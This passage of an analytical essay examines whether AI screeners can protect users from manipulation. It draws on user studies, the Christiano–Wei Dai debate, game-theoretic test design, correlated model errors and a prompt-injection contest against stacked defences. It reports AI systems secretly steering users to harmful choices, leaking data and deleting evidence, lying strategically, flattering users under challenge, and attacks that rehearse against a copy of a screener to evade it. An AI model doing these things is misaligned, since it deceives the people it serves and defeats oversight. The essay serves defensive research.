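Readers can become less wary of a message simply because a screener didn't flag it. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), 1,568 Americans looked at real and fake news headlines and said which they would consider sharing. Without labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines, the rate fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones. The increase disappeared when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on true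 headlines that had been checked, so people had probably taken the lack of a warning as a sign of approval.

The effect can be much smaller. In an earlier experiment with 5,271 people, the same team found that a less noticeable warning raised the perceived accuracy of unlabelled false headlines by less than one percentage point.

The break-even points differ widely:

| Case | Accepted with no screener | Accepted after passing | Accepted despite a flag | Break-even evasion rate |
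|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, screener blocks | 30% | 80% | – | 37.5% |
| Bono's analysts, if the AI had blocked | 17% | 46% | – | 37% |
| Bono's analysts, AI flags | 17% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
| Pennycook's headlines, stamps | 29.8% | 36.2% | 16.1% | 68% |

The last three break-even figures are calculated from the studies' results and assume that people's trust would not change with the evasion rate. In Pennycook's experiment, the stamps did more good than harm by a wide margin, because people became only slightly less careful about the unstamped headlines. Bono's analysts were good at the job unaided and relaxed a great deal when the AI cleared an email, so the AI would make them worse off at a much lower evasion rate.

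### Honest messages that never arrive

Suppose the widower's daughter emails to say that the charity's last treasurer resigned over missing money. If the woman from the charity attacks his screener to cause a false alarm, and it blocks that email, he will make his decision without having read it.

Such an attack needs no false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The screener could accurately summarise every email from the charity and still mislead the widower by withholding the one from his daughter. He could check the summaries against the originals and find no errors.

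A compromised screener also makes manipulative messages more effective when it blocks warnings from friends and relatives, because people without a screener often resist manipulation thanks to such warnings. The break-even calculation leaves out this effect because it treats each message separately.

A compromised screener could discredit a message, which is less drastic than blocking it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. The fact-checks correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but they called four true headlines false and were inconclusive about 13 other true ones. Belief in the four true headlines called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the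 two false headlines with inconclusive fact-checks rose by 9.12 points, so an attacker might gain something just by making a screener give inconclusive answers.

Overall, the AI's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks improved this by 18 points. The results for individual kinds of error come from only two and four headlines, and today's models would make fewer such mistakes. But a better model would not obviously change how readers respond to a wrong verdict, which is the finding that matters here, though people might well trust its mistakes more.

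Labels that don't address whether a claim is true can also mislead people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with images, some with a label saying that AI had made the image. The labels reduced belief in false claims that had AI-made images, as intended. They also made people less willing to believe true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Someone who wanted to spread a lie could therefore benefit from using a real photograph. The paper also cites research by Hameleers and Marquart, which found that maliciously applied misinformation labels can reduce the credibility of authentic content.

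A compromised screener might discredit the daughter's email most effectively with an accurate warning. A worried daughter may well write urgently and make her father feel guilty, so flagging her email for this would be correct. The screener would deceive him by not flagging the other woman's email, which uses the same pressure.

### When the screener's own words persuade

A screener that summarises or advises can change its user's mind directly. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, each kind moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also changed people's intentions and policy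 support, but those that stressed benefits had no statistically significant effect on either.

The effect was larger in an experiment on shopping. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products, each edited by hand into a favourable and an unfavourable version that covered the same features. The 278 participants saw the seller's description first, then the summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

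The figures below come from the researchers' fitted model and show how far each summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction:

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Favourable | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Favourable summaries may have had less effect than unfavourable ones partly because people who had just read a seller's description already liked the product, which left little room for their ratings to rise. Even so, the result suggests that a compromised screener could do more damage by disparaging an honest message than by praising a dishonest one.

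Reading order matters because people normally see a screener's summary first. In this experiment, participants then read the reviews, and when these contradicted the summary, they sided more with the reviews. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't get that correction. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them, and rated the reviews as more helpful.

Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged news headlines and then read AI explanations that were deliberately misleading. They then believed false headlines more and true ones less. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than it had been without any feedback.

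An AI with a hidden aim can do more in conversation than slant a summary. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three that were harmful in some way. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. For some participants, the researchers had secretly told the model to promote one of the harmful options.

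In the shopping situations, 61.4% of people who talked to this manipulative version moved to a harmful option, compared with 28.3% of those who talked to a neutral version. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the model a list of established psychological tactics made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need expertise in manipulation. However, participants were not spending real money, and the products had no brand names, which left participants with little to go on except the AI's advice. The model also had each participant's personality scores. A screener that had read someone's mail for years might in effect have the same information.

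A suspicious user who asks the screener to justify itself gives it another chance to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If they kept pressing, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion, then used a wider range of arguments.

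No attacker had tampered with GPT-4, so this was the ordinary behaviour of a model that is now old. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, possibly because that number includes people who never challenged the AI. The newer models in *Jagged Judges* often did the opposite and abandoned correct verdicts when someone objected. In both cases, the model's reaction to a challenge was a poor guide to whether its first answer was right.

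### Would the user notice?

Most people probably wouldn't notice that their AI assistant had been compromised, at least in a single session. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a general warning at the start, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time, even counting those who said they were unsure. They correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time. An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious raised the share who noticed something to 25%.

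One of the assistants replied to an email with the user's private information and then deleted the evidence. Only 9.3% of participants who received the general warning noticed anything odd. People who missed an attack often trusted the assistant more afterward, because it appeared to have done its job. IT professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants.

The participants in Sabour's experiment were somewhat more alert. In the shopping situations, 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative version mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, and 28.9% did when the model also had the list of tactics. But 86.8% of the first group and 78.9% of the second still rated the AI as helpful. The extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective.

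An attacker can also make the AI lie only some of the time. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI teammate. In each round, the students discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and 75% accurate. After that, it decided when to lie using a model of how its record affected the students' trust. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the most accurate student, so it seemed to be agreeing with the team's best player.

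The researchers tried two models of trust. A neural network trained on earlier games lowered the teams' scores significantly, while a simpler model based on psychological theory had a weaker effect that could have been chance. The students did learn to distrust the AI, but only after losing points because of it. The game also gave them the correct answer after every round, which a screener's user doesn't get. The widower might not find out for years, if ever, that his screener was wrong about the charity.

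No experiment has measured what happens when an attacker takes over a screener that someone has relied on for a long time. Musaffar's experiment comes closest, but its ten honest rounds all took place within a single game. Li and colleagues list studies lasting weeks or months as future work. Long use might make people familiar enough with a screener to notice an odd verdict, or it might get them out of the habit of checking.

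If long use of a screener led people to accept 95% of the manipulation it lets through, rather than 80%, the break-even evasion rate would fall from 37.5% to about 32%. A bigger worry may be that long use could also raise the share of manipulation people accept with no screener, which starts at 30%. Someone who has left the judging to an AI for five years may have become worse at it, and would then be easier to manipulate even after discovering the attack and switching the screener off.

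## Can a screener keep up with an attacker as capable as itself?

Many of the attacks described so far beat small, old or unprotected models. Better screeners might stop them, but attackers will have better models too. In 2021, Christiano and Wei Dai debated what happens when both sides are equally capable. Christiano's argument that the screener can keep up is fairly strong for messages about facts the screener can check. It is much weaker when the right answer depends on something only the sender knows, or on a moral question nobody knows how to settle.

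### Christiano's argument

A manipulator has to choose a message for its effect. The simplest method is to write many versions, predict how the target would react to each, and send the one most likely to work. The woman who wants the widower's house therefore needs to predict that a certain email would get him to change his will, for a reason he wouldn't accept if he thought it over. A screener as capable as her AI can read the same email and make the same prediction. Christiano concluded that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one.

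The screener can then act on its prediction. If the email relies on a false claim, the screener can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the screener can help the widower respond as he would want to respond to threats. The screener also has less work, since the attacker must evaluate every draft and the screener evaluates only the one that arrives.

The weak point is that a screener can predict an effect without knowing whether it is bad. The widower might change his will because the email is moving and everything in it is true. Christiano granted that his argument becomes less clear when nobody can tell manipulation from honest deliberation. He also conceded that the defender is more exposed than the attacker, though he thought deposits and legal liability would partly offset this.

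### What the attacker can't predict

Christiano also expressed the argument as a simple formal model. X is the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection. X′ is the judgement they actually reach, and X″ is their AI's best estimate of X, which the AI acts on. The attacker sends a message to distort X′ and hopes that X″ will shift with it.

Suppose the widower's AI estimates that, after ideal reflection, he would leave the charity £20,000. The AI and the attacker both predict that the email will add £50,000 to whatever he would otherwise have said. If he says £70,000 after reading it, the AI subtracts the £50,000 and keeps its estimate. If he says £80,000, the AI raises its estimate a little, because the email explains only part of the change, and if he says £60,000, the AI lowers its estimate. The attacker can't know in advance which way the estimate will move, because the AI subtracts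 any effect the attacker could foresee.

This follows from a basic rule of probability. If I is everything the AI knows beforehand, then E[E[X | I, X′] | I] = E[X | I]. In words, the average of the estimates the AI might hold after hearing from the widower equals its current estimate. The attacker's message adds nothing to I if the AI already knows everything the attacker used to choose it.

The rule protects the AI's estimate but not the widower, who still wants to leave £70,000. If he signs the will himself, the AI's correction helps only if he listens to it. The attacker can also do harm without steering the estimate. Christiano noted that a message with a predictable effect on X′ makes X′ a worse guide to X. If the AI can't tell whether the email added £10,000 or £100,000, it learns little from what the widower says and must rely on its old estimate, even if he has sincerely come to care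 about the charity.

The condition that the AI knows what the attacker knows is also hard to meet. The woman knows whether the charity is a sham, but the AI may not. Christiano listed further complications: nobody has defined the ideal process of reflection, an AI that defers to its user wouldn't simply treat his judgement as evidence, and an attacker may know more than the defender about other people whose opinions are relevant to the answer.

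### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to talk to him on the attacker's behalf, for years if necessary, until he adopts a certain religion or moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI must also avoid setting off his filters. Each message could look like part of an ordinary conversation about right and wrong. Wei Dai asked for an example of a sentence a screener might say about one of these messages. Christiano replied that he would need a more concrete description of the attack.

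The attack might depend on a philosophical error that neither the target nor his AI can detect. An AI can check a charity's accounts against an official register, but it has no comparable reference for checking arguments about what a man owes his children and what he owes strangers. Wei Dai argued that detecting such errors would require knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

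This seems to me the strongest objection, because it means that an AI able to produce manipulation may not be able to recognise it. The attacker only needs to know that an argument persuades people, while the screener needs to know whether it is sound. Making both more capable doesn't obviously remove the screener's disadvantage.

Wei Dai also worried about what filters would do to honest people. A screener might keep a model of what a friend would naturally say, and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated the friend, even if the friend had simply had a change of mind. If Wei Dai changed positions and wanted to tell Christiano, Wei Dai's own AI might warn that the message would raise the risk of being blocked. People would then learn to say what the filters expected, and the filters would determine which changes of mind could spread. An early mistake in the filters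 could become permanent, because anyone who proposed a correction would look like an attacker trying to weaken them.

Similarly, if the widower's daughter visited the charity and was impressed, a screener that had predicted she would oppose it might flag her praise as suspicious.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano said he had in mind a different filter, which would judge what a message is likely to do without trying to decide whether the sender has been compromised. That would be fairer to the daughter. But he accepted that his proposal would look much like the one Wei Dai had sketched when used against the slow campaign Wei Dai described.

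He had been thinking about everyday life, which he separated from a shared search for answers to hard moral questions. For those questions, he suggested that people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and could leave most of the deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change. He worried that communities might then find it hard to trust each other again, and worried more that people might keep arguing online without protection in the meantime.

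Postponement has significant drawbacks. A society may be able to put off some moral questions, but a man in his seventies can't put off writing his will until the arguments are over. Ignoring untrusted messages also shuts out honest strangers with good arguments, which is close to what Wei Dai feared.

### The drafts nobody sees

Christiano then made Wei Dai's attack more precise. The attacker's AI writes several messages that an honest person might plausibly write and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the attacker's desired conclusion. An equally capable screener can see that the message favours that conclusion, but without seeing the rejected drafts it can't tell whether the attacker selected the message or an honest person happened to write it.

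A message's slant is how strongly it pushes towards the conclusion. Suppose the slants of honest messages follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the attacker sends the most slanted of 10 natural drafts, its slant will be 1.54 on average. About 6% of honest messages are at least that slanted, so a single such message is unremarkable.

Slant is easier to detect across a series of messages than in a single one. The average of ten honest messages has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 1/√10, or 0.32. An average slant of 1.54 across ten messages is therefore about 4.9 standard errors from zero. Fewer than one in a million series of ten honest messages would have an average that high. This supports Christiano's view that a screener would notice after a few messages.

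However, an attacker who selects less aggressively can have a larger total effect before the screener detects it. The table assumes that the screener raises an alarm when the average slant reaches three standard errors.

| Drafts per message | Average slant | Honest messages at least that slanted | Messages before the alarm | Total slant by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 29 | 16 |
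| 10 | 1.54 | 6% | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% | 2 | 5 |

The attacker could also choose among drafts only for the messages that matter most. If one message in ten is the best of 10 drafts and the rest are natural, the alarm takes about 380 messages to go off, which is more than most people get from one acquaintance.

### Why a pattern isn't proof

Even a clear pattern doesn't show manipulation if the evidence really points that way. If the charity's treasurer did steal money, ten honest emails from the daughter would all count against the charity. They would also be far from zero, which is the wrong baseline for someone with a strong case.

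To interpret the pattern, the screener has to work out how slanted the messages ought to be, given the facts. A screener that can do that can judge the messages directly and hardly needs the pattern. Otherwise, it can't use the pattern to determine whether the sender is selecting drafts or has good evidence. Christiano conceded this, but thought the problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on information that other people have and the defender's AI lacks, or when the AI is meant to defer to a process that involves other people. The first condition is normal in the widower's case, because the woman has far more information about her charity than his assistant does.

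A screener that knew about the selection could correct for it. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who holds several anecdotes and may choose a slightly biased one. If the sender's bias is the same whatever the facts are, a receiver who knows the bias can shift the anecdote back by that amount. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) showed that selection even makes data more accurate when the receiver expects it and the noise follows a bell curve. In the drafts example, the best of 10 drafts varies less than a random draft, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1. Once the screener subtracts 1.54, it has a more precise guide than an honest message would have been.

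But the screener would need the number of drafts to make this correction. If it assumed 10 and the attacker wrote 100, about one standard deviation of slant would remain. If it made the same correction to the daughter's emails, which weren't selected from multiple drafts, it would unfairly discount what she wrote. The hidden drafts therefore do harm mainly because the screener lacks information about who is selecting and from how many drafts.

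### Rehearsing against a copy

An attacker can also use drafts to find the screener's mistakes. As in the adaptive attacks described earlier, the attacker tests drafts on their own copy of the screener and sends only a message that passes, so the defender never sees the failed drafts.

The screener described earlier passes any message scoring below 50 for manipulativeness. The attacker's messages averaged 60 and honest ones 35, with a standard deviation of 10. If all the attacker's drafts are equally manipulative, the differences in their scores are the screener's errors, and the lowest score among 100 drafts would average about 35, the same as for an honest message. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help, because it would block honest messages just as often. Drafts of one pitch tend to score alike, so a real attacker would need more than 100, but extra drafts are easy to produce.

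A screener as intelligent as the attacker's AI can still lose this way if it doesn't change, is available to the attacker and is sometimes wrong. The attacker then knows which of the screener's errors the message exploits and the screener doesn't, so the condition in Christiano's model fails.

One answer is to keep the screener secret. That is difficult for a product that anyone can buy, although the operator could limit how many messages each account may test. Secrecy also prevents honest senders from learning why their emails disappear and outside auditors from checking for a backdoor or a hidden loyalty.

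*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that operators can usually disclose a considerable amount about a decision system without enabling people to game it. It defines gaming as appearing more eligible for a good decision than one really is, so people who respond by becoming more eligible aren't gaming. If an operator announced that its screener flags artificial deadlines, a fundraiser might remove one from an appeal, making it less manipulative. People's responses can also correct a system's errors. The operator could publish such rules while keeping the model and its exact scores private.

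Another answer is to make the screener partly random, so that a draft that passes in testing might fail when the attacker sends it. According to Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Braverman and Garg argued that same year for random decisions as a way to improve accuracy and reduce the cost of manipulation. But the attacker can test each draft many times and choose the one that passes most often. If that draft passes 90% of the time, randomness stops one attempt in ten, which deters the attacker only if a failed attempt has consequences. The screener might also block an honest email on Monday and pass an identical one on Tuesday, which would be hard to explain to the sender.

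### Trusting good signs less than they deserve

Frankel and Kartik studied the less obvious answer of reacting less strongly to anything people can manipulate. Their examples include search engines, credit scores and school admissions, but their model also fits a screener.

Let x be how honest a message looks, and let η be how honest it would look if nobody were gaming the screener. The screener is meant to give trust that matches η, but it can measure only x, so it sets trust to βx + β₀, where β is the weight it puts on appearances. Senders respond by raising x to η + mβγ, where m is how easy appearances are to manipulate and γ is the sender's skill at gaming. A higher β makes gaming more rewarding, so x becomes a worse guide to η.

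A naive screener takes appearances at face value. A more careful one notices that senders have adapted, recalculates the best weight on x from the new data, and repeats this until the weight stops changing. Frankel and Kartik proved that this final weight is still too high. The best rule a screener can commit to always puts less weight on x than this, though never zero.

In their worked example, η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and m is 1. The errors below follow from their formula with the best possible β₀.

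| Rule | Weight on appearances | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore appearances | 0 | 1.00 |
| Take them at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Recalculate until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule to commit to | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive rule does no better here than ignoring appearances. Most of the improvement comes from recalculating, and commitment reduces the remaining error by about 9%.

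The operator has to commit to the best rule because that rule will look wrong once it is working. When senders game less, appearances become more informative, and a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data best. If the operator then raises the weight, senders game more and the advantage disappears. An operator that keeps retraining its screener on the latest attacks may therefore end up with a worse rule than one that deliberately underreacts.

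This advice is for operators large enough to influence how senders behave, such as major email providers. A phisher won't rewrite their messages because one person's private screener starts giving less weight to polish, so that screener might as well use whatever weight best fits current messages.

The result also assumes that rules take this linear form and that senders differ in their skill at gaming them. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the screener could subtract that amount. Frankel and Kartik suggest discounting the most manipulable features the most. For a screener, that probably means giving little weight to warm, professional prose and more to a long record of dealings with the sender.

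### When looking honest costs nothing

A screener that blocks messages has to give a yes or no, so the best design may differ. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for such decisions when the person being tested can secretly falsify what the test measures. The best test depends on how hard falsification is.

In one of their examples, adapted to this setting, a message's honesty ranges from −3 to 2, with every value equally likely. The screener aims to pass messages above zero. A sender can make a message look more honest. Larger changes take more effort, but the effort never reaches a certain ceiling. The table gives that ceiling as a multiple of what getting through is worth to the sender.

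| Ceiling on the cost of faking | Score needed for the best chance of passing | Honest messages passed | Dishonest messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | None |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | Some, with a chance of up to 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | Some, with a chance of up to 13% |
| 0 | No test helps | None | None |

When faking takes enough effort, the screener can separate honest from dishonest messages perfectly by setting the passing score higher than it would need to be if nobody faked. Honest senders who fall short of that score exaggerate enough to pass, but dishonest senders don't, because faking a passing score would take them more effort than getting through is worth. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this exaggeration by honest senders "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to allow it.

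At a ceiling of 1.3, a barely dishonest sender would use up 87% of the value of getting through by faking a perfect score, and would keep the other 13%. The screener removes the incentive to fake by giving that sender a 13% chance of passing without faking. At a ceiling of 1, the screener must also reject a fifth of honest messages to keep very dishonest senders from faking.

If an attacker can fake test results freely, the screener learns nothing from the test. It can only pass every message or block every message, depending on whether the average message is worth passing. Here the average value is below zero, so it should block them all. The screener can get useful information only by detecting the faking.

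This is worrying for a screener that sees only text, because AI can produce convincing text with almost no effort. But the model's basic version assumes that the screener can't detect falsification, and Christiano argues that an equally capable screener often can. The model also shows why he was sensible to emphasise deposits and liability, which make it expensive to pass as honest. A sender can produce a website with invented accounts for very little money, but would lose a £5,000 deposit if the charity were a fraud.

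Watching someone for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who can hire a worker, fire him or keep testing him on probation. A bad worker can imitate a good one, but this takes effort. Stronger tests give him more reason to imitate, and while he does so the tests can't expose him. The employer therefore has to keep the tests weak enough that a bad worker doesn't bother to imitate, which makes learning slow. If imitation takes little effort and probation is expensive, the employer does best to decide at once, without testing.

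Wei Dai's patient manipulator is close to that case, because an AI can keep up a friendly correspondence for years with little effort. Cetemen and Dilmé also found that an employer who could commit to a policy would keep testing just as hard even when nearly certain about the worker. A screener could likewise commit to checking a correspondent of five years as strictly as a new one. It would have a reason to relax, since the checks would almost always find nothing.

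### If one side is more capable

Christiano's main claim depends on the screener being roughly as capable as the attacker. Suppose the widower's AI predicts that the attacker's push will add only £30,000 to his answer, when it actually adds £50,000. When he says £70,000, the AI subtracts £30,000 and raises its estimate from £20,000 to £40,000, as a more capable attacker could have predicted. Attackers may usually have this advantage, because cost pushes everyday screeners towards small models, while an attacker can spend hours of computing on one valuable target. Even if both sides use the same model, the attacker may be able to use more computing per message.

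Christiano claimed only rough parity, but the writer Gwern has argued that the defender has an advantage. A more capable screener would foresee more of the attacker's pushes and make fewer errors for the attacker to find. Rehearsal could still work. If only one draft in 10,000 fooled the screener, an attacker who tested 10,000 independent drafts would have a 63% chance of finding one that did.

Extra capability also wouldn't show the screener the rejected drafts or facts that only the sender has. It might help with philosophical errors if the screener got better at judging arguments as well as predicting their effects, but nobody knows how to check whether its judgment has improved.

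The economic results depend on what it costs to look honest and whether the screener can stick to a rule, not on which side is more intelligent. A deposit could therefore protect the widower even if his screener were less capable than the attacker.

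## Do several screeners, or different ones, restore protection?

Several screeners can stop far more manipulation than one, but only if they miss different messages. Suppose two screeners each miss 10% of manipulative messages, and the widower sees a message only if both pass it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second screener misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of manipulative messages get through. If their mistakes overlap, so that the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get through.

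Correlated failure is the tendency of several screeners to miss the same messages. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the screeners' mistakes, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each screener has a miss rate of 10%, the rate at which both miss is 1% plus 9% times the correlation ρ. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At a correlation of 1, the second screener catches nothing the first missed.

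Extra screeners also add false alarms. If either of two screeners can block a message, and each independently blocks 5% of honest messages, together they block 9.75% of them. The table extends both calculations to more screeners, any of which can block a message.

| Screeners | Manipulation missed, unrelated mistakes | Manipulation missed, shared 4% blind spot | Honest messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
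| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.00% | 22.6% |

In the third column, every screener misses the same 4% of manipulative messages and makes unrelated mistakes about the rest. Adding screeners therefore can't bring the share that gets past all of them below 4%. That figure is an average over all attackers. An attacker who learns which messages they all miss can send only those, and they will pass every time.

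### What voting changes

Screeners' verdicts can be combined in ways other than letting any one of them block a message. The next table compares three rules for three screeners that each wrongly flag 5% of honest messages and make unrelated mistakes.

| A message is blocked if | Missed, when each misses 10% | Missed, when each misses 73.8% | Honest messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any screener flags it | 0.1% | 40% | 14.3% |
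| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 83% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 27% | 98% | 0.01% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake when screeners decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these conditions, the majority's reliability rises toward certainty as the group grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem (1785).

The theorem also works in reverse. If an attack fools each voter more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Suppose seven independent judges each fall for an attack 73.8% of the time, the highest rate that Maloyan measured for a single AI judge. The chance that it fools at least four of them is

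Σ C(7,k) × 0.738ᵏ × 0.262⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 7,

or about 92%. Voting would make the defender worse off than relying on one judge. If any of the seven could block the message, it would pass only by fooling all of them, which would happen 12% of the time. But at 5% each, their false alarms would block 30% of honest mail.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Long before language models existed, some engineers hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This relied on the teams making independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Most versions were very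 reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than independence predicted. People working separately had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises, and suggested that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. Better screeners will miss fewer messages, but a second screener may catch a smaller share of those the first misses.

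The effect on voting can be severe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

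At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single member beat the panel. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, which is a real case of the blind spot that the invented example set at 4%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right almost always. A user who learns that nine AIs have cleared an email could easily trust that verdict too much.

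Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed and counted the majority view as correct, so some of the models' "mistakes" are differences of opinion. The overlap in the models' answers is still relevant, because manipulation is also a matter of judgement.

Questions with clearer answers give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

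Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with systems built to make decisions, and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. The language models also made nearly all of one decision system's confident errors. The study did not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human ratings.

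Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, which is closer to measuring how often two screeners pass the same lie. When they read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family.

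Screeners' accuracy can matter more than their variety. Under the formula for joint misses, if two screeners each miss 10%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each screener's miss rate to 5% reduces joint misses to 2.0%. Adding a weak screener from another family may therefore protect less than adding a strong one from the same family.

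Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The test can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks like ordinary agreement. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30–78% of shared errors in written verdicts.

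### Layers of defence under attack

These studies measured accidental mistakes, but attackers look for mistakes that several screeners share. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Contestants knew which defences they faced and could keep trying without penalty. The table shows how many of the teams that attempted one of the levels eventually beat each defence on GPT-4o-mini.

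| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier trained to spot injections | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the email as data | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that it has changed task | 44.0% |
| A language model asked to flag injections | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often against the stacked defences as against the best single one, but one team in six still found a message that got past all of them. In a second round, the organisers strengthened several defences at once, and nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers couldn't tell which change had helped, and the second round was shorter and had fewer contestants.

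When the organisers replayed the first round's working attacks through the detectors, the language model caught 99.4% by itself. Adding the text classifier and two versions of TaskTracker, and counting an attack as caught if any detector flagged it, raised this to 99.8%. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, they would together have missed about 0.007% of attacks instead of 0.2%. The other detectors still caught about two thirds of the few attacks that the language model missed. The language model did worse on the second round's attacks, catching 96.5%, while the newer TaskTracker caught 99.8%.

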